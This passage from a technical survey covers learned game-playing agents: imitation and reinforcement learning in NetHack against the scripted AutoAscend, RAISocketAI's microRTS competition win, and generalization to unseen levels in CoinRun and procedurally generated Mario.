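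There were three hypotheses about how to make the networks play better. AutoAscend chooses a strategy before it chooses an action, so a network might play better if it did the same. AutoAscend has hand-written code that extracts facts from the map and messages, and a larger network might extract more of them. Finally, AutoAscend can recover from its mistakes, which a network might learn to do through reinforcement learning.

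### The recorded games

The NetHack Learning Dataset, a public collection from 2022, contains human games and 109,545 games by AutoAscend. The human games record what appeared on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, while the AutoAscend games include every keystroke. Testing the first hypothesis required the reason for each keystroke, which neither set records.

Piterbarg and colleagues added about a dozen lines to AutoAscend's code to log its active strategy at every step, then had it play 109,907 new games. The resulting dataset, HiHack, contains 3.24 billion transitions, each with the screen, the keystroke and a strategy label. Eleven of the 13 labels correspond to AutoAscend's strategies, one to its routine at the start of a game, and one to missing entries.

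AutoAscend's median score in these games was 5,147, close to the 5,422 in the earlier collection, but its mean was 19% lower. The researchers attribute the difference to a setting that ends a game after too many keystrokes that don't advance it.

### Copying keystrokes and strategies

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the recorded player's next action. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,a_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

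where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is what the network has seen up to then, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. If AutoAscend moved north and the network gave that move a probability of 0.8, the loss for that step is 0.22. If the network gave it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The game's score plays no part in the training.

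For their baseline, Piterbarg and colleagues used the architecture of Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, the third-placed neural entry in the challenge. At its core is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a running summary of the game from one step to the next. The hierarchical version adds a small network that predicts AutoAscend's strategy and 13 others that predict keystrokes, one for each label. Its loss at each step has two parts:

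$$-\log \pi^{\text{strategy}}_\theta(g_t \mid h_t)\;-\;\log \pi^{\text{key}}_\theta(a_t \mid h_t,\hat g_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the recorded strategy and $\hat g_t$ is the one the network predicted. Suppose AutoAscend is exploring and switches to fighting when a jackal appears. The first part penalises the network if it still predicts exploring, even if the same keystroke would suit both strategies. The second part trains the keystroke network that the prediction selected. Once trained, the agent no longer needs the labels, because it predicts its own strategy.

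The researchers trained six networks of each kind, using different random seeds, for 48 hours each on a single graphics card, then tested each network on 1,024 new games. The table gives mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Agent | Imitation only | Imitation plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 (403) | 1,204 (779) |
| LSTM with strategies | 931 (614) | 1,551 (972) |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 (914) | 1,326 (887) |
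| Transformer and LSTM with strategies | 1,151 (731) | 1,346 (894) |

AutoAscend scored 8,556 (4,918) in the same kind of test.

Predicting strategies raised the LSTM's mean score by about 40%. It also made the network larger, so the researchers trained a control with a larger output stage but no strategies. The control did no better than the baseline, so size doesn't explain the gain. Because the control neither switched between keystroke networks nor had the extra information in the labels, it doesn't show which of these produced the benefit.

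A transformer, which can look back directly at each of a fixed number of recent steps, scored lower with the strategies than without them when it learned from recordings alone. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helps networks that fit the recordings poorly but hurts those that fit them too closely.

### Larger networks and more recordings

Without strategies, adding the transformer doubled the LSTM's mean score. This partly supports the second hypothesis, but the transformer also changed what the agent could remember. It looked back over 64 steps, while the LSTM used with it summarised the whole game. When the researchers removed the LSTM, the score fell sharply, so reading the current screen well was not enough.

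Further scaling helped little. A transformer with twice as many layers did worse, and when the researchers varied the number of recorded games from 10 to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at around 1,000. They concluded that more data and larger models would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) got much better results by scaling up. They ran AutoAscend until they had recorded about 55 billion steps, 17 times as many as in HiHack. They then trained transformers of many sizes with different compute budgets and found that each budget had a best size. A network that is too small cannot learn enough from the recordings, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough of them. This may be part of the reason the larger transformer did worse in the earlier study, where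 every network trained for the same 48 hours, although Piterbarg and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

With the best size for each budget, the mean score $R$ followed a regular curve in the amount of computing $C$:

$$R = \frac{1}{a\,C^{\gamma} + b}$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the results. Since $\gamma$ is negative, the first term in the denominator shrinks as the compute budget grows, and the score approaches a ceiling of $1/b$. Under one fitting method, the best use of ten times the compute is a network about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.1 times as many steps. A second method favoured larger networks.

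Tuyls and colleagues tested the curve by training networks with more computation than any they had used to fit it. These networks took five to six and a half days each to train and scored slightly better than predicted. The best averaged 7,784 points playing a Monk of the human race, compared with the previous best of 4,504 for a network trained only on recordings. The choice of the Monk, one of the stronger roles, explains little of the improvement over the earlier scores of around 1,000, because a clone with the Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 architecture had scored only 1,058 with the same character.

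AutoAscend averaged 17,274 in that role, more than twice the best clone's average, and the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's average. The two studies reach different conclusions about how much scale can achieve, but both conclude that it would not be enough to match AutoAscend. The same method did reach the recorded player's level in seven of eight Atari games. In NetHack, more of the relevant information is missing from the screen than in those games.

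Tuyls and colleagues found that predictions of AutoAscend's keystrokes kept improving as the network's input covered more past steps, up to about 4,096. Adding the hero's inventory to the input also improved them. AutoAscend may have identified a healing potion by its shop price thousands of steps earlier. If the network's input no longer includes that shop visit, two positions that call for different actions give it identical input, and it can at best learn how often AutoAscend chose each action.

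*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 article on the software behind these experiments, describes other information that networks often lacked. Many could not read an open menu or tell that one was open, so they sometimes pressed movement keys while in a menu. To throw an item, they had to match a letter in a message with a letter in the inventory. The article's proposed interface displays the options and lets the agent choose one directly. In small test worlds, each change made a previously very difficult task learnable, but in the full game, all the changes together improved exploration only modestly. Better observations therefore help, as the second hypothesis predicted, but their absence was not the networks' main limitation.

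### Why copied play drifts

A neural network trained to copy AutoAscend makes mistakes that lead to positions missing from the recordings it learned from. The network that Guo and colleagues trained to copy an Atari planner had the same problem.

Half of the games in HiHack last more than 27,496 steps. If a network departs from what AutoAscend would have done once in 1,000 steps, it departs about 27 times in a game of that length. Even at one departure in 10,000 steps, the chance of getting through without any is only

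$$0.9999^{27{,}496} \approx 6\%$$

Many of the network's departures from AutoAscend's play are harmless, because a different key may be just as good. Others lead to positions for which the recordings contain few examples. If the network presses the wrong second key when throwing a dagger, for example, it may face a prompt that rarely came up in AutoAscend's games. Its next choice is then more likely to be wrong too, which can take the game even further from anything in the recordings.

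The networks' progress through the dungeon fits this account. In the tests by Piterbarg and colleagues, AutoAscend reached level 3.1 on average, while the networks trained only by imitation averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. Their training data included deeper levels, but they seldom got far enough to use what they had learned from it.

### Practice and forgetting

Piterbarg and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test the third hypothesis because it lets a network practise in the positions its own mistakes lead to. They continued to train the networks on the recordings while also rewarding them for points in new games. The LSTM's mean score rose by 83%, and the hierarchical LSTM's by 67%. The transformer without strategies hardly improved. Transformers also trained more slowly, so 48 hours may not have been long enough for them.

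With practice, the best hierarchical LSTM survived for an average of 11,435 turns, up from 6,983, but its average depth stayed at level 1.09. It had mainly become better at surviving on the first level, where it could keep collecting points, so a higher score doesn't show that a network learned to correct its errors.

The study's main gains are in median score. The best network trained only by imitation scored 914, 127% more than the baseline LSTM's 403. With reinforcement learning, the best network scored 972, 25% more than the baseline's 779. The baseline in both comparisons is the Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 architecture, which the researchers retrained in 48 hours, not that team's result in the challenge.

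AutoAscend's median score was still five times as high as the best network's. For the 2021 contest, the challenge report gives the ratio as "nearly threefold". Piterbarg and colleagues give it as "over four times", most likely because they compared AutoAscend with Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 instead of the higher-scoring hybrid RAPH.

The largest improvement from practice was in a network that was already much stronger. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started with a network that Tuyls's group had trained to imitate AutoAscend, which scored just over 5,000 as a Human Monk. When they trained this network further with reinforcement learning alone, it got worse and did not recover.

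They explain this by dividing the game into positions near the start and positions far from it. The clone has learned about both from the recordings, but at first it plays almost entirely on level 1. Each adjustment that improves its play there also changes the numbers that determine its play on level 4, and it gets no experience on level 4 to correct the damage. By the time it reaches level 4, it has forgotten what the recordings taught it about that level.

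An experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge shows the effect more directly. The researchers trained a network on the part of the game from room 7 onwards and then had it learn the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in room 7 fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate rose once the network reached room 7 again, but never returned to its original level.

The remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the original clone, $\pi_*$:

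$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Taking the positions $s$ from the new games is called kickstarting, while taking them from the old recordings amounts to rehearsal. Kickstarting raised the score to more than 10,000, and rehearsal came second.

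Rehearsal was better than kickstarting at preserving the ability to solve NetHack's Sokoban puzzles, which the agent rarely had a chance to use. Wołczyk and colleagues tested the networks on these puzzles from the positions where AutoAscend had first entered them. Kickstarting had trouble because the agent's early games never reached Sokoban, while rehearsal kept drawing examples from the recordings. Solving the puzzles earns no immediate reward but gives the hero useful equipment later, so training an agent to score points does little by itself to preserve the skill.

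The penalty is not the only reason for the higher score. Earlier agents that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, including one that used kickstarting, had scored between 2,000 and 3,000 as Human Monks, but they built on much weaker imitators. Wołczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty can keep the network close to the clone where the clone plays badly.

### Has a trained agent passed AutoAscend?

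The closest comparison is for the Human Monk, since the same role appears in all of these results.

| Agent | Mean score as a Human Monk |
|---|---|
| Clone with the Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 architecture | 1,058 |
| Large-scale clone | 7,784 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning and kickstarting | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The best trained agent in the table reaches 61% of AutoAscend's score, in one of the stronger roles. The challenge ranked agents by their median score over all roles, so outscoring AutoAscend in this table would not have been enough to win.

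The leading trained agents of 2025 and 2026 learned from their own play instead of AutoAscend's recordings. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained a hierarchical agent for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. Its controller chose between two goals, gaining points and gaining health, and decided how many steps to pursue each one. All parts of the agent learned at the same time.

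One of the team's small test worlds shows why this can help. The hero faces a horde of zombies, too many to fight at once, next to a temple that the zombies cannot enter. Retreating to heal takes dozens of steps and earns no reward until the next fight. Agents without a hierarchy stopped improving at about five kills, while the hierarchical agent kept improving. In NetHack, the hierarchical agent also scored highest among the agents that did not use a language model. Adding the health reward to an ordinary agent did not help in NetHack, and neither did using a hierarchy without the health goal.

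The best version also used rewards from a language model and set what Henaff and colleagues describe as a new state of the art on NetHackScore, the older scoring task with far fewer actions than the challenge. They mainly used the Monk, changed the command for eating, and compared their agent with other trained agents. Their result therefore does not show whether the agent plays better than AutoAscend.

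*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by letting the controller mix several goals in different proportions. Its agent trained for 40 billion steps with the full set of actions. The controller received a reward for seeing new parts of the dungeon. The other goals were returning to an earlier level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience.

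This agent regularly visited the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle, a landmark between levels 5 and 9 of the main dungeon. It found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent in the study. To find it, the agent had to learn to go back up as well as down.

Matthews and colleagues also concluded that hierarchy helped their agent by making it explore more varied behaviour, rather than by letting a controller plan further ahead, which is the usual explanation. Reinforcement learning multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives weight mainly to the next 100 steps or so, and 0.9995 to the next 2,000. Even when its controller used a factor close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent outperformed an ordinary agent that used 0.9995. Hierarchy may have helped the clones of AutoAscend in some other way, since they copied their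 strategies from recordings and did not have to explore.

The change of reward makes comparison with AutoAscend even harder. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* measures exploration. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains a language model on NetHackScore, but its main measure is an estimate of progress based on human games. An agent that often reaches the Oracle probably gets deeper than AutoAscend, which reached level 3.1 on average in tests by Piterbarg and colleagues. But AutoAscend's developers wrote it to score points, and going deeper was seldom worth the risk. None of these studies shows a trained agent beating AutoAscend under the rules of the 2021 challenge, which used random roles, the full set of actions and a ranking by median score.

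## A learned agent wins the microRTS competition

No neural agent had finished ahead of the hand-written entries in the NetHack Challenge, but one did in microRTS, a small strategy game. RAISocketAI won the 2023 IEEE microRTS competition against ten entries, all programs with explicit rules. In *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, its developer, Goodfriend (2024), describes it as the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the event.

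### The game and its earlier winners

Two players compete on a grid, which ranged from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64 cells in the 2023 competition. Each player usually starts with a base and at least one worker. Workers collect resources and build bases and barracks. Barracks produce light, ranged and heavy soldiers. Light units are fast enough to catch ranged ones, ranged units can hit heavy ones from a safe distance, and heavy units withstand attacks by light ones. Both players act at the same time, and each has 100 milliseconds per step to give orders to all its units.

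The microRTS AI competition began in 2017. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues wanted entrants to work on the research problems of strategy games without the engineering that a commercial game like StarCraft demands (*The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*, 2018). The competition gives every agent a forward model, and its main track has no hidden information or chance events.

Planners mostly did not win under these conditions, despite their success in Mario. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) lists earlier entrants by type. Scripts won in 2017, 2020 (CoacAI) and 2021, while Tiamat, which used Monte Carlo tree search, won in 2018. In 2020, even LightRush and WorkerRush, scripts that attack early with one type of unit, finished above a plain tree search. A likely reason is the number of possible moves. If a player has ten units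 and each can stay put or move in four directions, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations for a single step, far more than in Mario.

Neural agents had done well only in narrower tests. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) introduced an agent that took 63 hours to train and beat most of the competition's bots, but it played only one map and always started in the top left corner. Its hardest opponent was Droplet, which combines scripts with tree search. Droplet usually destroyed the agent's first barracks, which other bots rarely did, and the agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources.

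### How RAISocketAI plays and learns

RAISocketAI's main network takes in the whole map and outputs an action for every cell, whether or not there is a unit on it. A filter then removes the cells that don't hold one of the agent's own units, along with orders that would be illegal or pointless, such as moving into an occupied cell. In the 2021 project, an agent trained with this filter won 82% of its games, while one trained without it won none.

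Goodfriend trained the network with PPO, and gave it three rewards. The first pays for useful steps such as building units, the second for the balance of units between the two sides, and the third only for winning or losing. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each and adds them up:

$$A = w_1 A_{\text{steps}} + w_2 A_{\text{units}} + w_3 A_{\text{win}}$$

The weights on useful steps, the balance of units and winning start at 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 and end at 0, 0.01 and 0.99, so that the network learns sensible behaviour first and then learns to win. Suppose that ordering another soldier has an advantage of 1 for useful steps, 0 for the balance of units and −0.2 for winning, because the resources were needed elsewhere. At the start the total is 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.80, so training encourages the order. At the end it is −0.99 × 0.2 ≈ −0.20, so training discourages it.

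For the first 300 million steps, the network played only against itself and its earlier versions. It then won 91% of its games against the bots from the 2021 tests, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend trained it for three more rounds. In the first, half of its games were against CoacAI. In the other two, half were against either CoacAI or Mayari, the 2021 winner. By the end, the network beat each bot about 90% of the time.

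This network had trained on small maps, and it won less than 10% of its games on a 32 by 32 map called DistantResources. Goodfriend copied the network and trained the copy on that map alone for another 100 million steps, which raised the win rate above 90%. He did the same for two other announced maps.

The network was also too slow for the largest maps, since a map with four times as many cells needs about four times as much computation. Goodfriend trained smaller networks for those maps, and the finished agent chose among seven networks according to the map and the speed of the computer. Training took 70 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics card), and about a quarter of that went into networks for a single map.

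### The 2023 tournament

The tournament used 12 maps, eight announced in advance and four hidden until afterwards. Only the announced maps counted towards the ranking. On each map, every agent played every other agent 20 times, ten from each starting position. The organisers also entered six baseline agents, which could not win the competition.

| Agent | Type | Win rate as first player |
|---|---|---|
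| Mayari (baseline) | Hand-written | 82% |
| 2L (baseline) | Program generated by a computer search | 76% |
| RAISocketAI | Neural | 72% |
| ObiBotKenobi | Hand-written | 66% |

RAISocketAI was the best of the eligible entries, but two symbolic agents, Mayari and 2L, had higher win rates. RAISocketAI beat both in direct matches, winning 65% of its games against Mayari and 60% against 2L. Mayari finished higher because it hardly ever lost to weak opponents, while RAISocketAI lost about 14% of its games against a baseline that acts mostly at random.

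The probable cause is slow computers. A time limit can hurt a large neural network as well as a planner, and RAISocketAI skipped its turn whenever its network took longer than 100 milliseconds. The organisers split the games on each map into separate runs, and on one of the 8 by 8 maps RAISocketAI won 98%, 100% and 100% of its games in three runs but 5% and 28% in the other two. Leaving out all such outliers raises its average win rate over both starting positions from 74% to 84%, about level with Mayari. But Goodfriend picked the outliers after seeing the results, and an agent has to work on the computer it is given.

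The next table compares the competition with Goodfriend's own tests, in which the agent played LightRush, WorkerRush, CoacAI and Mayari on one computer.

| Map | Size | Own tests, four opponents | Competition, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers8x8A | 8 × 8 | 99% | 66% |
| FourBasesWorkers | 8 × 8 | 100% | 95% |
| NoWhereToRun | 9 × 8 | 98% | 84% |
| basesWorkers16x16A | 16 × 16 | 97% | 100% |
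| TwoBasesBarracks | 16 × 16 | 97% | 75% |
| DoubleGame | 24 × 24 | 98% | 80% |
| DistantResources | 32 × 32 | 94% | 54% |
| BloodBath | 64 × 64 | 25% | 34% |

On DistantResources, the competition's computers were probably too slow for the main network. The smaller network that replaced it had won 61% of its games in Goodfriend's tests. On BloodBath, the agent did poorly even in those tests. It beat WorkerRush 98% of the time but never beat the other three opponents, although the network for maps of that size had taken 19 GPU-days to train. Attacking as early as possible works well on the other maps, but BloodBath seems to reward building up an army first, which the agent did not learn to do.

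### General skill or preparation?

Much of RAISocketAI's strength came from preparation for the announced maps. Its main network was nearly useless on DistantResources until it had trained there. On an unannounced map larger than 16 by 16, the agent would have used one of two general networks, which Goodfriend calls "policies of last resort". These won about 40% of their games and never beat CoacAI or Mayari.

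The hidden maps would have tested this directly, but Goodfriend reports results only for the announced ones. According to the microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025), hidden maps are meant to discourage strategies written for specific maps. Results on hidden maps do not count towards the ranking, because the organisers know these maps in advance and want to be able to enter agents too. Programmers can also prepare for announced maps, but a script that sends its soldiers to the nearest enemy works on a map of any size, while RAISocketAI needed a new network.

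A high win rate against training opponents also did not guarantee the agent success against new ones. On FourBasesWorkers, where there were no slow runs, it won all its games against Mayari, a training opponent, but only 20% against ObiBotKenobi, which it had not trained against. Unfamiliar opponents were not always a problem, though, as the agent won 95% of its games against ObiBotKenobi on basesWorkers16x16A, compared with 10% on TwoBasesBarracks.

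There is some evidence of more general skill. After the competition, Goodfriend trained three new networks, one for each range of map sizes, with no extra training for individual maps. Together they won 88% of their games in the same kind of test, the same share as RAISocketAI, and 99% on DistantResources. One network can therefore learn several maps at once. But Goodfriend tested these networks only on maps they had trained on, so the tests don't measure how well a learned agent would play on a new map.

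### Why training worked here but not in NetHack

The later networks also provide the closest comparison with NetHack, because they started by copying a symbolic agent. Goodfriend trained them on games played by Mayari, much as other researchers had trained networks on AutoAscend's games. They won 44% of their games against Mayari after imitation alone, and 84% after further training by reinforcement learning. In NetHack, the networks trained on AutoAscend's games stayed well behind it even after reinforcement learning.

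One difference from NetHack is that the games were much shorter. The new networks' games on DistantResources lasted about 925 steps, roughly a thirtieth of a typical AutoAscend game. In a shorter game, a network trained to copy another player has far less time to drift into unfamiliar positions, and a win or loss comes soon enough to show which actions were good. On BloodBath, where games averaged 3,500 steps, practice made the network worse. Its win rate fell from 40% to 5% against Mayari and from 20% to zero against CoacAI.

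MicroRTS and NetHack also differ in their opponents. A network playing a copy of itself faces an equally strong opponent, so it both wins and loses from the start of training. CoacAI and Mayari then served as harder opponents. A NetHack agent has no equal opponent and almost never wins, so its developers have to reward something else, such as points. MicroRTS also shows the player the full game state, and losing one worker rarely decides the game.

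It helped that microRTS takes little compute to simulate, but so does NetHack. RAISocketAI needed only about 1.5 billion steps to train all its networks, far fewer than KakaoBrain used for a single NetHack policy.

Practice could still erase skills, as it did in NetHack. On TwoBasesBarracks, the copied network won every test game against LightRush before practice and none afterwards. LightRush had appeared in the recordings but was not among the practice opponents for maps of that size. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, although Goodfriend did not test it.

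Copying did not reduce the project's total computing time either. It took 23 GPU-days and the practice another 49, though two-thirds of this time went into BloodBath. For the maps up to 16 by 16, copying and practice together took 7.5 GPU-days, compared with about 24 for RAISocketAI's main network.

### Competitions since 2023

The 2024 winner, TMA, was again a script. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes it as four hand-written scripts with a controller that picks one at every step. Workers and soldiers each have an attack script and a defence script. The controller then adjusts details such as the number of workers and the mix of soldiers.

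Leenders and colleagues trained two agents and tested them on the map basesWorkers16x16A against 12 opponents. RAISocketAI, a learned agent, was the strongest, so TMA's win does not mean that scripted agents have overtaken learned ones.

| Opponent | Ordinary PPO agent's win rate | Agent trained to follow strategic commands |
|---|---|---|
| TMA | 100% | 95% |
| ObiBotKenobi | 55% | 97% |
| RAISocketAI | 1% | 34% |

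The new agents had trained against TMA but not against the other two, which makes TMA look weaker than it is. The map was also one of RAISocketAI's best. The second agent did about as well when Leenders and colleagues fixed its commands for the whole game, so its advantage did not come from adapting its strategy to the opponent.

In 2025 the organisers announced ten maps, all 16 by 16, leaving out the large maps that had caused RAISocketAI the most trouble. They also added an informal track for methods that need more time or special equipment. The competition's home page links to the results but does not list the winner.

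In *InnateCoder* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote programs in a small language made for microRTS, and a search used parts of them to build a complete strategy. Leenders and colleagues describe the results as competitive with past winners. Combining programs from both models gave the best average win rate against CoacAI, Mayari and RAISocketAI, but reduced the win rate against Mayari. The researchers think this is because the search improved its strategies against other programs in the same language, which Mayari does not use. RAISocketAI showed the same dependence on training opponents.

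Other language models play the game themselves. In *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025), eight models from 2024 or earlier chose among prewritten skills. GPT-4o won 84.3% of its matches against the other seven, but this figure cannot be compared with competition results because the opponents were different. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, held at an IEEE conference in 2026, used six fixed opponents on 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 maps. The strongest past competition winner among them was CoacAI, from 2020, so even a perfect score would not show that a language model can beat Mayari or RAISocketAI. Lucas wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* (2026) that in Planet Wars, a related strategy game, "human ingenuity and RL" had produced better agents than language models had.

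## Learned Mario players on unseen levels

RAISocketAI's win in microRTS did not show how well a learned agent plays a map it has not trained on. Platform games are good for measuring this because a program can generate thousands of levels, so researchers can train an agent on some, test it on others and compare the results.

### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun to measure generalization. The character starts on the far left of each level and has to reach a single coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. Each level has one of three difficulty settings, which affect its length, height and number of obstacles. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image with the character's speed painted into one corner.

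Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels. The researchers then tested each agent over 10,000 attempts and counted each attempt separately. They used two kinds of network, a small one like those common in Atari research and a larger one from the IMPALA project.

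| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks almost always won on those levels but failed a third of the time on new ones. They had plenty of opportunity to memorise those 100 levels. Agents trained on unlimited levels saw about two million of them, or an average of 128 steps per level. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times.

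The larger network played new levels no better than the smaller one when both trained on 100 levels, but far better when both trained on 4,000. With 500 training levels, making the agent take occasional random actions during training improved its play on new levels more than standard remedies such as covering parts of the image did.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. The same study included randomly generated mazes in which the agent saw only nearby cells. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point only with 64,000 training mazes.

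Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to 16 generated games, including CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. In one experiment, the agents trained on levels in a fixed order, moving on after a success and returning to the first level after a failure, roughly as agents train on Atari games. In most games they mastered the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

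### Training on up to 50,000 Mario levels

CoinRun's designers kept it simple so that existing algorithms could master it. It was less clear whether the same approach would work in Super Mario Bros. The networks that Togelius and colleagues evolved in 2009 had trouble with unfamiliar levels, and in 2026 Arimura and colleagues still considered it an open question whether a model-free agent could win them reliably.

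Their levels came from a generator that Shu, Liu and Yannakakis (2021) described in *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network trained on 15 levels of the original game turns 32 numbers into a segment of 14 by 14 tiles. A second program repairs faults such as broken pipes. A third, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the numbers for each new segment so that the level varies without becoming a jumble.

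Arimura and colleagues made four training sets, of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 levels, and used PPO to train three agents on each set. All 12 agents had the same network design and trained for the same number of steps. Training gave priority to the levels in the set that an agent had played least. The researchers then tested the agents on 1,000 unseen levels, each with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. They mention no such filter for the training levels, so the test levels probably had more enemies than a typical training level.

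The three agents, a runner, a killer and a collector, differed only in their rewards. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = \Delta S_t + 5\,W_t + 2.5\,B_t$$

where $\Delta S_t$ is the number of 16-tile stretches that Mario enters for the first time and $W_t$ is 1 if he wins. The bonus $B_t$ is always 0 for the runner. For the killer it counts enemies killed, up to a limit in each stretch that stops the agent from collecting kills in one place indefinitely. For the collector it counts coins, mushrooms and fire flowers. Because progress pays only at the end of each stretch, an agent can turn back for a coin without losing anything.

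The collector earns as much for two coins as for winning the level. In a level with ten stretches, it would earn 25 points by picking up eight coins and dying halfway, but only 15 by going straight to the goal without collecting anything. One might therefore expect the runner to win most often.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
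| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

These are the shares of test levels that each agent won in at least one of ten attempts. The runner came last with every training set, even though winning made up a larger part of its reward. The study does not explain why. Frequent small rewards may make learning easier, or the collector may play more slowly and so have more time to react. With 50,000 training levels, the collector's attempts lasted 187 steps longer than the runner's on average, though it must have spent some of that time on detours for coins.

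Training on more levels helped. In a statistical model of the results, ten times as many levels multiplied the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by 3.70 for the runner, 2.83 for the killer and 4.34 for the collector. These are averages, and the gains shrank sharply as levels were added. Going by the raw win rates, the runner's odds rose more than eightfold between 100 and 1,000 levels, doubled between 1,000 and 10,000, and rose by only 8% between 10,000 and 50,000.

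The killer got worse when the number of training levels rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest that it did not get enough practice on each level. Total training time was fixed, so the agent played each level about a fifth as often, and fighting is riskier than running or collecting and may take longer to learn. The killer also killed a smaller share of the enemies after training on 50,000 levels, which fits this explanation. However, the CoinRun agents that played nearly every level only once did best on new levels, so a lack of repetition is not harmful in itself. The killer may simply have needed more training overall. An unlucky training run is also possible, since the study doesn't report how many runs are behind each figure. Training the killer for longer on the 50,000 levels would help decide between these explanations.

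The study also gives no win rates for the training levels, which in CoinRun helped distinguish overfitting from generally poor play. Without them, readers can't tell whether the runner stopped improving at about 65% because it was still overfitting to the training levels or because its network, reward or training time limited it on all levels.

In the final stage, the researchers used recordings of human games and adversarial imitation learning to train the agents to play more like people. The agents' preferred action matched the recorded human action in 1.5% of situations before this stage and 32.4% after it. Agents that learned from the recordings alone had the highest match rate, 39.7%, but did not become competent players.

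### What best-of-ten leaves open

In the CoinRun study, a win rate of 98% means that 98 of every 100 attempts succeed. The best-of-ten win rates in Mario are a much weaker indication of how often a single attempt succeeds. The ten attempts can differ because the agent picks each action at random, using the probabilities its network outputs.

If the agent wins level $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit for that level is

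$$1 - (1 - p_i)^{10}$$

Apart from luck, the reported win rate is the average of this probability over the 1,000 levels. Many different sets of probabilities produce the same average, and the runner's 64.8% is consistent with two extremes.

If the runner always wins 64.8% of the levels and never wins the others, the extra attempts make no difference, and its average success rate per attempt is also 64.8%. That is the highest the rate can be, because the chance of winning a level in ten attempts is never lower than the chance of winning it in one.

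At the other extreme, the runner has the same chance $p$ on every level. Setting $1 - (1-p)^{10}$ equal to 0.648 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.352^{1/10} \approx 9.9\%$$

This is the lowest average that could produce 64.8%. Only the first success on a level counts, so ten attempts help most when successes are spread evenly over the levels. If some levels are easier, more of the agent's successes are repeats on levels it has already won, and it needs a higher average to reach the same figure.

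| Agent and training levels | Reported win rate, also the highest possible average per attempt | Lowest possible average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, 50,000 | 64.8% | 9.9% |
| Killer, 10,000 | 82.3% | 15.9% |
| Killer, 50,000 | 68.0% | 10.8% |
| Collector, 50,000 | 85.5% | 17.6% |

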